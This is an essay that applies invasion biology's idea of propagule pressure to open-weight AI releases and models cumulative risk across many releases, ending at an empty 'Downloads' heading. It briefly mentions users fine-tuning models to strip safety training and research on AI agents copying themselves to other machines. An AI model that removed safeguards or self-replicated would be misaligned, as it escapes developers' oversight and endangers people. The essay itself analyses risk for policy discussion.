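# Open-weight AI releases and propagule pressure: what repeated introductions imply about risk

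## What is propagule pressure, and why compare it with published model weights?

Propagule pressure measures how many individuals of a species arrive each time it is introduced to a new place, and how many times it is introduced, whether deliberately or by accident. The term comes from invasion biology, the study of species that people move to new places and the harm some of them do. Most single introductions fail, but species that arrive often and in large numbers tend to settle more often.

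Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights after that. Each developer may reasonably conclude that their own release, considered by itself, is unlikely to cause lasting harm. Invasion biologists have spent decades studying a similar problem, in which each introduction of a foreign species will probably fail, yet foreign species keep accumulating. Whether their reasoning applies to AI models depends a good deal on why it works for beetles and birds.

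### Size, number and the stages of an invasion

A propagule is whatever arrives in a new place, such as a seed, a spore, a batch of eggs or a pair of birds. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) call the number of individuals in one introduction the propagule size, and the number of separate introductions the propagule number. Twenty beetles released together give the same propagule pressure as four beetles released on each of five occasions, but the propagule size and number differ.

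Two related terms are easy to confuse with propagule pressure. The first is "propagule rain", the offspring that an established population scatters around itself, which Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, distinguishes from introduction effort, which people supply from outside. A poor competitor may persist in a meadow as long as gardeners keep planting it nearby, and vanish once they stop. If a species replaces its own losses, stopping the supply will not remove it. The second term is colonisation pressure, the number of different species that people bring to a region. It affects how many of the arriving species will settle, while propagule pressure affects whether a given species will.

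Biologists usually divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The cane toad in Australia went through all four. People carried the toads from their native range in the Americas (transport) and released them in sugar-growing country, hoping they would eat the beetles destroying the cane (introduction). The toads bred in the wild without further imports (establishment), then moved across the continent (spread). They also poisoned native snakes, birds and mammals that tried to eat them. Such harm is called impact, and it should be treated separately from spread because a species can travel far and do little damage. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) avoids the word "invasive" in its headings for this reason. The Convention on Biological Diversity reserves the word for species that spread and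 threaten biodiversity, while other authors apply it to any foreign species that spreads.

The line between one stage and the next is partly a matter of convention, so any rate of "establishment success" depends on where researchers draw it. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, a study of Taiwan, counted a species as introduced once someone had recorded escaped birds in the field, and as established once there was at least one record of young leaving a nest. The earlier work whose method it adapted required two records of breeding.

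### The tens rule and its exceptions

The best-known estimate of how many introduced species succeed is the tens rule, which the biologist Mark Williamson and his co-authors drew up from data on introduced plants and animals. It puts the success rate at about 10% for each stage. Jeschke (2011), in *What we know and don’t know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, gives the common version, in which about 10 of every 100 introduced species establish themselves and 1 becomes invasive. Pearson describes a three-step version, in which 10% of arriving species survive, 10% of the survivors form lasting populations, and 10% of those become pests. This version leaves one pest per thousand arriving species instead of one per hundred because the count starts earlier.

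Measured rates differ widely from 10%, and most are higher. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, traced all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Only about 5% of these species had crossed the Atlantic with human help. About half of those established themselves, and about half of the established species spread. About a quarter of the introduced species therefore spread, compared with the 1% that the rule predicts.

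Plants are less successful invaders than vertebrates, but in most places they still exceed the 10% predicted by the tens rule. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024) summarises Pfadenhauer and Bradley's analysis of distribution data on more than 12,000 species, which found that on average 17–25% of established foreign plants go on to do damage. The figure ranged from 7.2% on some continental mainlands to 33% on tropical islands, so a single worldwide percentage would mislead managers almost everywhere. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* cites a review by Jeschke and Pyšek that also found no empirical support for the tens rule and proposed 25% for plants and invertebrates.

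One exception to the rule points to the role of propagule pressure. Insects imported by agencies to eat weeds have established themselves 61% of the time, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because the agencies deliberately released large numbers. Deliberate introductions do not always succeed this often. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* (Vercken, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) cites establishment rates of around 10% for invasive weeds and up to 30% for conservation programmes and for biological control generally, even though the people running such programmes choose the site carefully.

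All of these percentages share some weaknesses. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that failed introductions mostly go unrecorded. A worm that arrived with a potted plant and died in the first dry summer appears in no database, so the recorded success rate is too high. Including recent introductions has the opposite effect, because some species take decades to establish. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental plant species cultivated in Hawaii since 1840. Of these, 420 (5.3%) had naturalised, meaning that they had formed wild populations. Among the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, 253 (31%) had naturalised, compared with 167 of the 7,051 more recent arrivals, a little over 2%. Some of the gap may come from differences between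 the plants that people favoured in each period, but judging the recent arrivals by their record so far could still greatly underestimate their eventual rate.

Pearson gives several reasons for such delays. The simplest is that a population can grow exponentially for years before anyone notices it, because doubling a very small number gives another very small number. He also uses the term "invasion debt" for the invaders that will still emerge from past introductions after new introductions have stopped.

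Another limitation is that these figures are rates per species, and a species in the database may have been introduced once or two hundred times. A species that failed every time but the last still counts as one success. A 10% rate per species is therefore compatible with a much lower chance per introduction, so the tens rule cannot be used to estimate the chance that any single introduction will succeed.

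### Why small founding populations die out

Many introduced populations die out because their surroundings don't suit them. A tropical plant will not last in the Arctic however many seeds arrive. But populations often die out even in planned introductions, where biologists choose the place to suit the species. Vercken and colleagues attribute those failures to the populations themselves, above all their small size.

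Chance is the simplest reason that small introductions fail. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, four founders will all be the same sex one time in eight, and the population will die out. For twenty founders, the probability is about one in half a million. Chance differences in survival and breeding also matter more in small populations. The death of two females has little effect on a population of a thousand, but it ends a population that has no other females. Ecologists call these chance effects demographic stochasticity. Droughts and hard winters are a separate risk because they affect every individual at once, and a large population is more likely to have some survivors from which to recover.

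Allee effects also reduce growth per individual when a population is small, for example because mates may fail to find one another. If the effect is strong, a population below a certain threshold shrinks on average even in good conditions. A weak effect slows a small population's growth without stopping it. Experiments and simulations show that this distinction matters for repeated introductions.

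A small group of founders also carries few genetic variants. Its descendants soon have to breed with relatives, which tends to lower survival and fertility, and natural selection has little variation to act on if the new place differs from the old one. Vercken and colleagues tested for this in a parasitic wasp, *Trichogramma chilonis*. They started 108 laboratory populations with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females from one of three geographic strains, gave each population either two or ten patches of moth eggs, and followed them for five generations. In the small habitats, populations with few founders were more likely to die out, but the difference appeared only in the third to fifth generations. By then the populations had already filled the available space, so bad luck at the start is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect a genetic Allee effect, in which inbreeding eventually harms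 the descendants of a few founders. However, the paper's title puts a question mark after that explanation, and some treatments had only two replicates.

More founders help against all of these causes. Later introductions can also bring in mates and unrelated genes, arrive in a better year, and restart a population that has already disappeared.

### What the studies found

Cassey and colleagues carried out the first quantitative review of the whole literature. From about 3,000 papers, they kept 56 that had statistically tested whether propagule pressure predicts establishment. These contained 96 separate relationships, covering plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The researchers converted every result to a common scale (Fisher's *z*) and got an average of 0.47, with a 95% credible interval from 0.34 to 0.59. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 on the ordinary scale from –1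 to 1, which is substantial for field ecology but leaves much of the variation in establishment to other causes.

Effects in individual studies varied widely, from strongly positive to none, and one study of foreign fish in California's rivers found a negative effect. Differences in methods of analysis accounted for most of the variation that Cassey and colleagues could explain. Studies that also accounted for other variables found a weaker effect, probably in part because the other studies' estimates for propagule pressure had included the effects of traits such as high fertility. Effects were somewhat stronger in animals than in plants. Historical surveys did not give weaker results than experiments, although the researchers had expected them to because old records contain gaps and errors. The researchers also found no evidence of publication bias. Finally, they tested a suspicion that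 the whole effect came from one famous set of records, on the birds that nineteenth-century societies released in New Zealand. The effect there was larger than average, at 0.74, but its interval overlapped the overall mean.

Eleven of the studies were experiments with raw data on which populations had survived. In these, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (interval 7.0 to 18.5). In an invented example where 10 founders succeed 25% of the time (odds of one to three), multiplying the odds by 11.1 gives a success rate of about 79% for 100 founders, and multiplying again gives about 98% for 1,000. The first tenfold increase adds 54 percentage points and the second only 19, because a probability cannot rise above 100%.

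In the data, the number of founders affected establishment most between 10 and 100, and by about 100 the average success rate was already close to its maximum. Cassey and colleagues concluded that border authorities need to cut releases "essentially into single figures" before they can be fairly confident of preventing establishment. Even then, some very small groups succeed, and only complete exclusion rules out establishment.

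For a comparison with AI releases, the most important question is whether propagule size and propagule number differ in their effects. In their review, Cassey and colleagues found no difference between studies of the two, but 56 of the relationships concerned size and only 14 concerned number, so the test was not strong. Historical records don't help much either, because species that people introduced many times usually arrived in greater total numbers too.

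Separating the effect of the number of introductions from the effect of their size takes an experiment that holds the total number of individuals fixed. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, did this with red flour beetles. They put a total of 20 beetles into each of 842 small plastic boxes. Some boxes received all 20 at once. Others received ten in each of the first two generations, five in each of the first four, or four in each of the first five. The food was almost entirely corn flour, which was new to the beetles and much poorer than the wheat flour they came from. Preliminary tests suggested that a population would grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation instead of 3.36. In half the boxes, the quality of the food also varied randomly between generations.

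By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations with five small introductions were alive, compared with about 80% of those with one or two. Random variation in food made no detectable difference to survival at that point. The repeated introductions helped because new beetles restarted populations that had died out. This happened in 104 of the 602 populations that had more than one introduction. It happened at least twice in twelve of those, and three times in one.

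The 18-point gap should be interpreted with care because, at the seventh generation, the single-release populations had gone seven generations without new arrivals, and the populations with five introductions only three. Koontz and colleagues therefore also compared survival three generations after the last arrival in each case. Five small introductions then gave 99% survival, statistically indistinguishable from one large release, while two batches of ten did worst, at 92%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that continuing arrivals keep a population going and restart it when it fails, but gives much weaker support to the idea that dividing a fixed number of founders into more groups is better in itself.

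Other work is divided on that second idea. Koontz and colleagues cite an experiment in which several small introductions of Pacific oysters led to 65% more animals than one large introduction. They cite another, with a freshwater shrimp-like animal, in which the single large introduction did better. Simulations by Drolet and Locke suggest that Allee effects are one reason for the disagreement. More and smaller introductions worked better unless Allee effects were present, in which case fewer and larger ones did, presumably because each small group started with fewer animals than it needed.

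*Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* (Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral, 2021) used a computer model to examine the effect of extra arrivals over a longer period and with many species at once. It simulated an island of 25 one-hectare plots and gave the native plants 500 years to settle down. For the next 1,000 years, either one or ten foreign plants landed each year, drawn at random from a pool of 100 species. In 480 runs, 28 species spread beyond the plot where they had landed. Runs with ten arrivals a year had almost four times as many of these invaders as runs with one, so invasions increased less than proportionally with arrivals. The design implies about 2.6 million arriving plants across all runs, almost all of which failed or spread no further than their first plot. The model is a simplification and 28 is a small number, but the results clearly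 illustrate how frequent arrivals can lead to invasions even when each arrival has a tiny chance of success.

### Published weights

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

Many companies keep their models' weights private. The user sends a request over the internet, the company's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. After launch, the company can still watch for misuse, refuse certain requests, change the model for everybody at once or switch it off. It can also close a customer's account, a power that *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* stresses when comparing closed and open models. The same post notes that anyone can download an open model anonymously,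 so the developer has no account to close.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A release is the first publication of the weights of a model or model family. A variant is a model made by modifying published weights, for example by training them further on new text. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer can keep the training data and much of the method private.

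Publication is irreversible because digital copies are exact, easy to make and beyond the publisher's control. A developer who regrets a release can delete the files from its own site and ask others to do the same. It cannot delete them from the disks of people who have already downloaded them, and it usually does not know who those people are. It also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. An old copy works as well as it did on the first day, and it can run on an offline machine, where the developer cannot see what it does.

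The same could be said of any program that people have downloaded. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the think tank CFG argues that open-weight AI still needs its own rules because weights cannot be recalled, users can remove the safety training with very little effort, and thousands of variants without safeguards are already in circulation. The response is a submission to policymakers that argues for a position, and the number of variants doesn't show how many people use them or for what. But the point about safeguards does identify a difference from ordinary software. Most people who run a program with a security hole want it fixed because it endangers them, whereas someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them restored.

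No common authority decides which releases go ahead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes a tiered system in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment. Such an assessment still covers only one model at a time unless somebody also tracks the total across releases.

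### The comparison

A defender of the comparison can argue that many releases may together make lasting harm likely, even if each developer is right that its own model is unlikely to cause it. "Lasting harm" here means serious harm that withdrawing the model or correcting it later would not undo. Each release makes a capable system permanently available to people its developer cannot identify. Nearly every release will most likely cause no lasting harm, but the releases keep coming, and each developer answers only for its own. If every release adds some chance of lasting harm, however small, and those chances are at least partly independent, then the probability of avoiding any such harm across the whole series falls with each release.

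The biological evidence supports this argument. In the beetle experiment, more than a hundred populations failed and then started again with the next delivery, so an earlier failure did not rule out later success. The Hawaiian plants show that a record can look reassuring because it covers only a short period. A biologist who saw a long series of failed introductions would not conclude that introductions are safe, because a low chance of success would also produce such a series.

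This does not, however, justify applying the whole concept of propagule pressure to AI. In biology, more arrivals raise the chance of establishment because each arrival is another attempt and because arrivals help one another by supplying mates, genes and numbers. The argument about releases relies only on the repeated attempts. It is an open question whether separate models, or separate copies of one model, could help each other in a comparable way, and that question is linked to the dispute over whether released models could ever persist without people running them. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is also much older than ecology, so an argument that relied on it alone would not need the comparison with biology.

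Even the term "propagule pressure" fits open-weight releases only loosely. Five developers publishing five different models is more like bringing five species to an island than bringing one species five times, so colonisation pressure is at least as close a match. A single release that many people download is like one large introduction or many small ones, depending on whether one counts releases or downloads. "Establishment" in biology also means that a population sustains itself, but the harm that worries critics of open release doesn't require this, since one person using a model once for an attack may be enough.

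No published work appears to apply the term propagule pressure to model weights, though several authors have made related comparisons. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026), a blog post by DiscoPosse, likens the rush to put language models into medicine, finance, education and defence to the release of cane toads in Australia. The comparison is about a remedy that turns out worse than the problem, and it would be the same if people had released the toads only once. Other writers have compared AI development with natural selection, arguing that competition will favour systems with undesirable traits. Their argument is about which systems survive and doesn't consider the number of introductions.

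The closest existing work seems to be *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which treats AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) as a population. Its subtitle, "Collaboration Creates a Population Threshold for Takeoff", describes what an ecologist would recognise as a strong Allee effect. Its references include a study of how fast invasions advance under such effects and recent tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines. However, the paper is about the growth of a population of running agents, not the number of times developers publish weights. The comparison between releases and introductions is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and neither ecologists nor writers on open-weight AI have tested it.

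## How do small chances add up over many releases?

Let p stand for the per-release chance, the probability that one open-weight release leads to lasting harm. That release then passes without lasting harm with probability 1 − p. If a second release has the same chance, and its outcome does not depend on what happened to the first, both pass without lasting harm with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For N releases the probability is (1 − p)^N. The cumulative risk, meaning the probability that at least one of the N leads to lasting harm, is the remainder:

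cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.001, or one in a thousand, the cumulative risk is about 10% after 100 releases. It reaches 50% after 693 releases, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. This value of p, like the others in the calculations below, is an illustration, not an estimate for real models.

When the cumulative risk is small, it is roughly N × p, the number of releases times the chance that each one is harmful. Underestimating p by a factor of ten therefore lowers the estimate about as much as ignoring nine releases out of ten. The approximation becomes less accurate as N × p grows. A thousand releases, each with a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, would produce one harmful release on average. But the chance of at least one is about 63%, not 100%, because some series of a thousand would contain two or more harmful releases and others would contain none.

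The formula needs p to cover a stated period, since an old model could still contribute to harm many years later. The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter on ships' ballast water, similarly notes of repeated species introductions that, over infinite time, any invasion with a nonzero probability will eventually happen. The value of p should also include only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. Otherwise, two models that would each have enabled the same attack count as two separate dangers.

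### When arrivals help or hinder one another

Invasion biologists use the same formula, but for them N is usually the number of individuals in one introduction, and p is the chance that a single individual founds a lasting population. The National Academies derive it for animals that ships release when they discharge ballast water, which they carry for stability. They then define α = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, and rewrite the formula in the equivalent form 1 − exp(−αN). When p is small, α is almost the same number. For example, when p = 0.001, α is 0.0010005.

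The advantage of the second version is that it is easy to extend. Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, developed a method for estimating establishment that allows for Allee effects. The formula gains one more parameter, c:

probability of establishment = 1 − exp(−αN^c)

When c is 1, each individual is a separate attempt with the same chance, and the formula reduces to the simple one. When c is above 1, individuals do better in larger groups, which represents an Allee effect. When c is below 1, each additional individual contributes less than the one before. The table shows invented examples, with α set in each column so that 1,000 individuals together have a 63% chance.

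| Individuals introduced | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 27% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 86% | 98% |

With c = 2, doubling a small group roughly quadruples its chance of success, so the curve is S-shaped, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100%. With c = 1, the curve has no flat start. This difference matters for preventing invasions, because cutting an introduction from 100 animals to 10 lowers a 1% risk to about 0.01% if c = 2, but only to about 0.1% if c = 1.

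The value of c also determines whether dividing the animals into groups matters. Suppose people release 1,000 animals as ten groups of 100, too far apart to help each other. With c = 1, the chance that at least one group establishes is 63%, the same as for a single group of 1,000. With c = 2, it falls to about 10%, because every group is too small. With c = 0.5, it rises to 96%. This agrees with the simulations by Drolet and Locke. The division matters less when the groups are close together, because small releases behave more like one large release the nearer they are in space and time, as the National Academies note.

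Leung and his co-authors used zebra mussels, which boats carry between lakes, to test whether allowing for an Allee effect improves predictions of invasion. They fitted their model to records of mussels in 1,589 Michigan lakes from 1992 to 1996, using boat traffic to estimate how many mussels arrived because they had no counts. They then checked its predictions against invasions from 1997 to 2001. With an Allee effect, the model gave lakes that were later invaded an average probability of invasion four times that of lakes that were not, compared with twice without the effect. They correctly predicted up to nine times as many invasions as a random model would have.

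An Allee effect can also come from a population's surroundings. Kramer and Drake, whose work the National Academies describe, used laboratory measurements of a water flea, *Daphnia magna*, to simulate introductions with and without predators. The curve had the simple shape without predators but became S-shaped when they were added, because a predator that eats a few animals a day can eliminate a small population but makes little difference to a large one.

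Crowding has the opposite effect. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a study of common ragweed, uses a formula in which each seed's chance of establishing falls as more seeds arrive. The chance that at least one plant establishes is 1 − (1 − P × N^D)^N, where P is the chance for a lone seed, N is the number of seeds, and D is between 0 and −1. If P is 0.01 and D is −0.5, each of 100 seeds has a chance of 0.001. Together they have about a 10% chance of producing at least one established plant, compared with 63% without crowding.

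In *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, Klimasmith, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which extra individuals made little difference but extra introductions might. They gave each pot of grass one dose of a soil bacterium, either live at one of four concentrations or heat-killed as a control, and later checked whether any remained. They then fitted a model by Stringham and Lockwood, which uses the formula above for each introduction and multiplies the chances of failure across introductions. With concentration on a logarithmic scale, the fitted c was 0.19. The fitted model implies that raising the concentration from about 150 cells per millilitre to 485 million increases the chance of persistence only from 57% to 67%. At 3.3 million cells per millilitre, it implies a 65% chance of persistence after one application, 88% after two and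 96% after three.

Each pot received only one dose, so the figures for repeated doses are extrapolations. Klimasmith and colleagues point out that the model gives every introduction the same parameters, although even bacteria that soon die out can change the soil community that the next dose meets. A sequence of AI releases raises the same difficulty. The simple formula for cumulative risk corresponds to c = 1, with releases in place of individuals. If harm required someone to combine several models, releases would reinforce one another and c would be above 1. If most of the danger came with the first model to have a given ability, later releases would add less and c would be below 1. There is no measured value of c for AI releases, so setting c = 1 is a simplification.

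### When the chance differs or is unknown

Some models are more dangerous than others, so p varies between releases, but this variation does not by itself invalidate the formula. Suppose the value of p for each release is drawn independently from a range with an average of 0.001. Before anyone knows these values, each release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing lasting harm, and the outcome of one provides no information about the next. The cumulative risk after 1,000 releases is therefore still 63%. The result is the same whether every model is slightly dangerous or, on average, one model in a thousand is certain to cause harm and the rest are harmless.

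The result changes if p is unknown but the same for every release. Suppose there is a 90% chance that open-weight models of a certain kind cannot cause lasting harm at all, and a 10% chance that each release has a 1% chance of doing so. The average p is again 0.001. But if the models cannot cause lasting harm, no number of releases will change that, so the cumulative risk can never exceed 10%. After 1,000 releases it is almost exactly 10%, compared with 63% for independent draws.

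A beta distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a probability, gives a less extreme example. With parameters a = 0.1 and b = 99.9, its mean is 0.001. The probability that p is below 0.001 is about 83%, and the probability that it is above 0.01 is about 2%. The cumulative risk over N releases is 1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. The table compares this risk with the risk when p is known to be 0.001.

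| Number of releases | p known to be 0.001 | p shared but unknown, mean 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 29% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |

The cumulative risk passes 50% after 693 releases with a known p, but only after about 100,000 with the shared unknown p, because much of the average value of p comes from a small probability that p is high. If p is high, the first few hundred releases will probably include a harmful one, and further releases can hardly increase the chance of *at least one*. If p is very low, further releases also add almost nothing to the risk.

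Although the cumulative risk is lower, the average amount of harm is the same. After 1,000 releases, the expected number of harmful ones is one in both columns, because linking the outcomes doesn't change the average. Shared uncertainty bunches the harms together, so in the example with two possibilities there is a 90% chance of no harmful releases and a 10% chance of about ten. The 21% should reassure someone who cares only whether lasting harm ever happens, but not someone who cares about its total amount.

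For introduced species, the shared unknown is often the climate. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, applied the beta formula to dung beetles, which Australia's national science agency released between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. Here N is the number of beetles released at one site, all of which share that site's conditions. For *Onthophagus gazella*, 223 of 293 introductions succeeded, but the number of beetles released, which ranged from 53 to 7,380, had almost no bearing on which ones did. The fitted values of p clustered near 0 and 1, meaning that most sites were either hopeless or so favourable that even the smaller groups succeeded.

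Larger groups of *Onitis alexis*, by contrast, did succeed more often. Conditions varied much less between sites for this species, and each beetle had a low chance of founding a lasting population, 0.0019 on average. If that chance had been the same at every site, a group of 60 would have had an 11% chance of success and a group of 2,000 a 98% chance. Group size therefore matters most when individual chances are low but not negligible and vary little from place to place. Duncan warns that the result also depends on the range of group sizes in the data, and these records include few small groups.

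Variation in conditions can also hide the shape of the curve. In *Quantifying invasion risk*, Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) showed that it disproportionately reduces the success of larger populations, which they call "the opposite of an Allee effect" and expect in most real data. The experiments that Cassey and colleagues pooled may be an example. If 10 founders succeed 25% of the time, the simple formula predicts 94% for 100 founders, because the introduction fails only if all ten groups of ten fail. The measured increase in odds gives only 79%. Differences in conditions could explain the gap, although the experiments covered many species and the researchers fitted a different type of curve.

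Even individuals in the same water at the same time may not succeed or fail independently. Gertzen, Leung and Yan (2011), in *Propagule pressure, Allee effects and the probability of establishment*, put between 1 and 32 spiny water fleas into each of 19 enclosures in a Canadian lake. They expected chance differences in growth to be unrelated from one flea to another, so that good and bad luck would average out as a population grew. Their results suggested that luck may be correlated across a population, in which case extra animals provide less protection against bad luck. A single flea introduced early in the season still had about a 15% chance of establishing a population, and ten fleas had more than a 50% chance at any date.

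Several separate introductions protect against bad conditions better than one large one. According to *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, larger groups mainly reduce the effect of chance births and deaths, while more introductions mainly reduce the effect of a changing environment. Ten introductions in ten different years are unlikely to all meet a drought, so their outcomes are closer to independent than those of ten groups arriving in the same week.

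AI releases probably have both shared and separate sources of risk. If defences against a type of attack are inadequate, every model that could help with that attack is riskier, and the risks from identical copies of one model are linked even more directly. But developers train and test their models differently, and some models have abilities that others lack. If part of the uncertainty in the example above is shared and part is specific to each release, the cumulative risk after 1,000 releases is between 21% and 63%.

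However the outcomes are linked, the cumulative risk can't be more than the sum of the individual risks or less than the largest of them. For 100 releases that each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk, it must lie between 0.1% and 10%. If the releases are independent, it is 9.5%, which is close to the maximum. So while N × p is small, dependence between releases could make the cumulative risk much lower than the simple formula gives, but not much higher. A mistake in p itself could matter far more.

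### What a clean record proves

Many releases have already passed without lasting harm, which someone might cite as evidence that the risk per release is very low. If each release independently has the same probability p of causing lasting harm, the probability that n releases all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, since any higher p would make it smaller. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

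After 37 clean releases, the upper bound on p is 3/37, or about 8% (the exact figure is 7.8%). The record cannot rule out a value that high at the usual 95% confidence level, but this does not mean that p is probably near 8%. If p were 0.001, the chance of 37 clean releases would be 96%, and if p were 0.01, it would still be 69%. The record therefore does little to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred, yet over the next 100 releases those values give cumulative risks of 10% and 63%. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 3,000 clean releases in total.

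A best estimate of p, unlike a bound, requires a starting assumption about its value. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 37 clean releases, his rule gives the next one a 1 in 39 chance of causing lasting harm, or 2.6%. Starting instead from the beta distribution above gives 0.07%. The two estimates use the same record but differ by a factor of 35, because with this little data the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. A single harmful release would change the estimate much more than another clean one. If the 38th release caused lasting harm, the estimate from the beta distribution would rise from 0.07% to 0.8%.

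These calculations also depend on p staying the same. If it changes, 3/n is still approximately a bound on the *average* p of the releases so far, but not on p for the next release. Suppose p starts at 0.0001 and doubles after every ten releases as models become more capable. The first 37 releases then have only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, but the next 63 have a 64% chance. Better safeguards or defences could make p fall instead, but a clean record alone is not enough to tell whether p is rising or falling.

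A record of failures can be badly misleading when conditions change, as Duncan's dung beetle data show. *Onthophagus gazella* failed in all 37 introductions to places where the average temperature in the wettest quarter of the year was below 15°C. By the 3/n rule, the chance of success at such sites was probably below about 8%. Where that average was above 25°C, all 172 introductions succeeded. Someone who had seen only the cold sites could have calculated the bound correctly, but would have been wrong to apply it to the warm ones.

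Delay causes a different error, because a release that has not yet caused harm should not count as a full success. If 25 of the 37 releases took place within the last year, and lasting harm always takes more than a year to appear, only 12 releases have been out long enough for harm to appear. The bound then rises from about 8% to 22%, although nobody has observed any harm. If harm appears gradually, each release should count in proportion to the share of its eventual harm that would have appeared by now. That share is hard to estimate before any harm has happened. The gap between old and recent arrivals among the Hawaiian ornamental plants suggests how large the effect might be.

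Rising capability and delayed harm also make each other worse. The newest models are generally the most capable and have had the least time for any harm to appear, so a clean record is mostly evidence about older, weaker models.

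## What counts as one introduction when weights can be copied exactly?

A record of 37 clean releases means little without a definition of a release. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had overtaken all its rivals in downloads. By Alibaba's count, the family contains more than 460 published models. Other people have made more than 300,000 derivatives from them, and downloads have passed 3 billion. Qwen could therefore count as one introduction if the unit is the family, more than 460 if it is the published model, more than 300,000 if it is the derivative, or more than 3 billion if it is the download.

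The choice of unit can badly distort a risk estimate, though it doesn't change the actual danger. Suppose each unit independently has a one in a thousand chance, p, of causing lasting harm. The cumulative risk from Qwen is then 0.1% if the whole family counts as one unit and 37% if each published model does. If each derivative counts as a unit, lasting harm is practically certain. Smaller units therefore need a smaller p. They are also more likely to succeed or fail together, so the simple formula, which assumes independence, suits them less well.

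### Families and variants

A model family that a developer trains from scratch resembles a species arriving for the first time. The family has its own combination of abilities and weaknesses, and one developer decides whether to publish it.

Lists of families differ because their compilers must decide which models matter. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a hand-picked collection of 792 models from the past two years, or about 400 a year. Hugging Face is the main website for sharing models, and its *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases there in the 29 days to 14 July 2026, or about 190 a year. If p is one in a thousand, the cumulative risk from a year's releases is 33% at the higher rate and 17% at the lower one.

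Both lists also mix very different entries. The 15 releases range from a speech model with 556 million parameters to a model with 952 billion. Developers also publish one design in many sizes and versions. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. Models in a series usually share much of their training data and method, so these 66 models amount to far fewer than 66 independent releases.

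A variant is more like a new strain of a species that is already present. A hardier strain of an established weed adds something new, whereas another packet of the same seed only adds more plants. Public counts of AI models are hard to interpret because they include both variants and exact copies.

The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face, each of which holds the files for one published model, rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day. These figures are from Hugging Face's summer report, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Many of the repositories have nothing to do with chatbots or agents. *Beyond the Binary* counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site in July 2025.

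Even for one model family, counts of variants differ by source. Alibaba's figure of 300,000 Qwen derivatives is twice the roughly 150,000 that Hugging Face reported the same month, according to a Chinese technology news item, 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, had put the number on Hugging Face at over 100,000. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, excluding derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as copies that only repackage a model for home computers. Even with these exclusions, their data show a spike in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam.

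Most variants attract hardly any users, so in ecological terms the typical variant is like seed that was never sown. Of the 2.96 million repositories, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads ever, while 1.5%, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. In a review of activity up to 2025, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) A single determined user could do harm with one of these variants, so download counts are a poor measure of their importance.

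### Downloads

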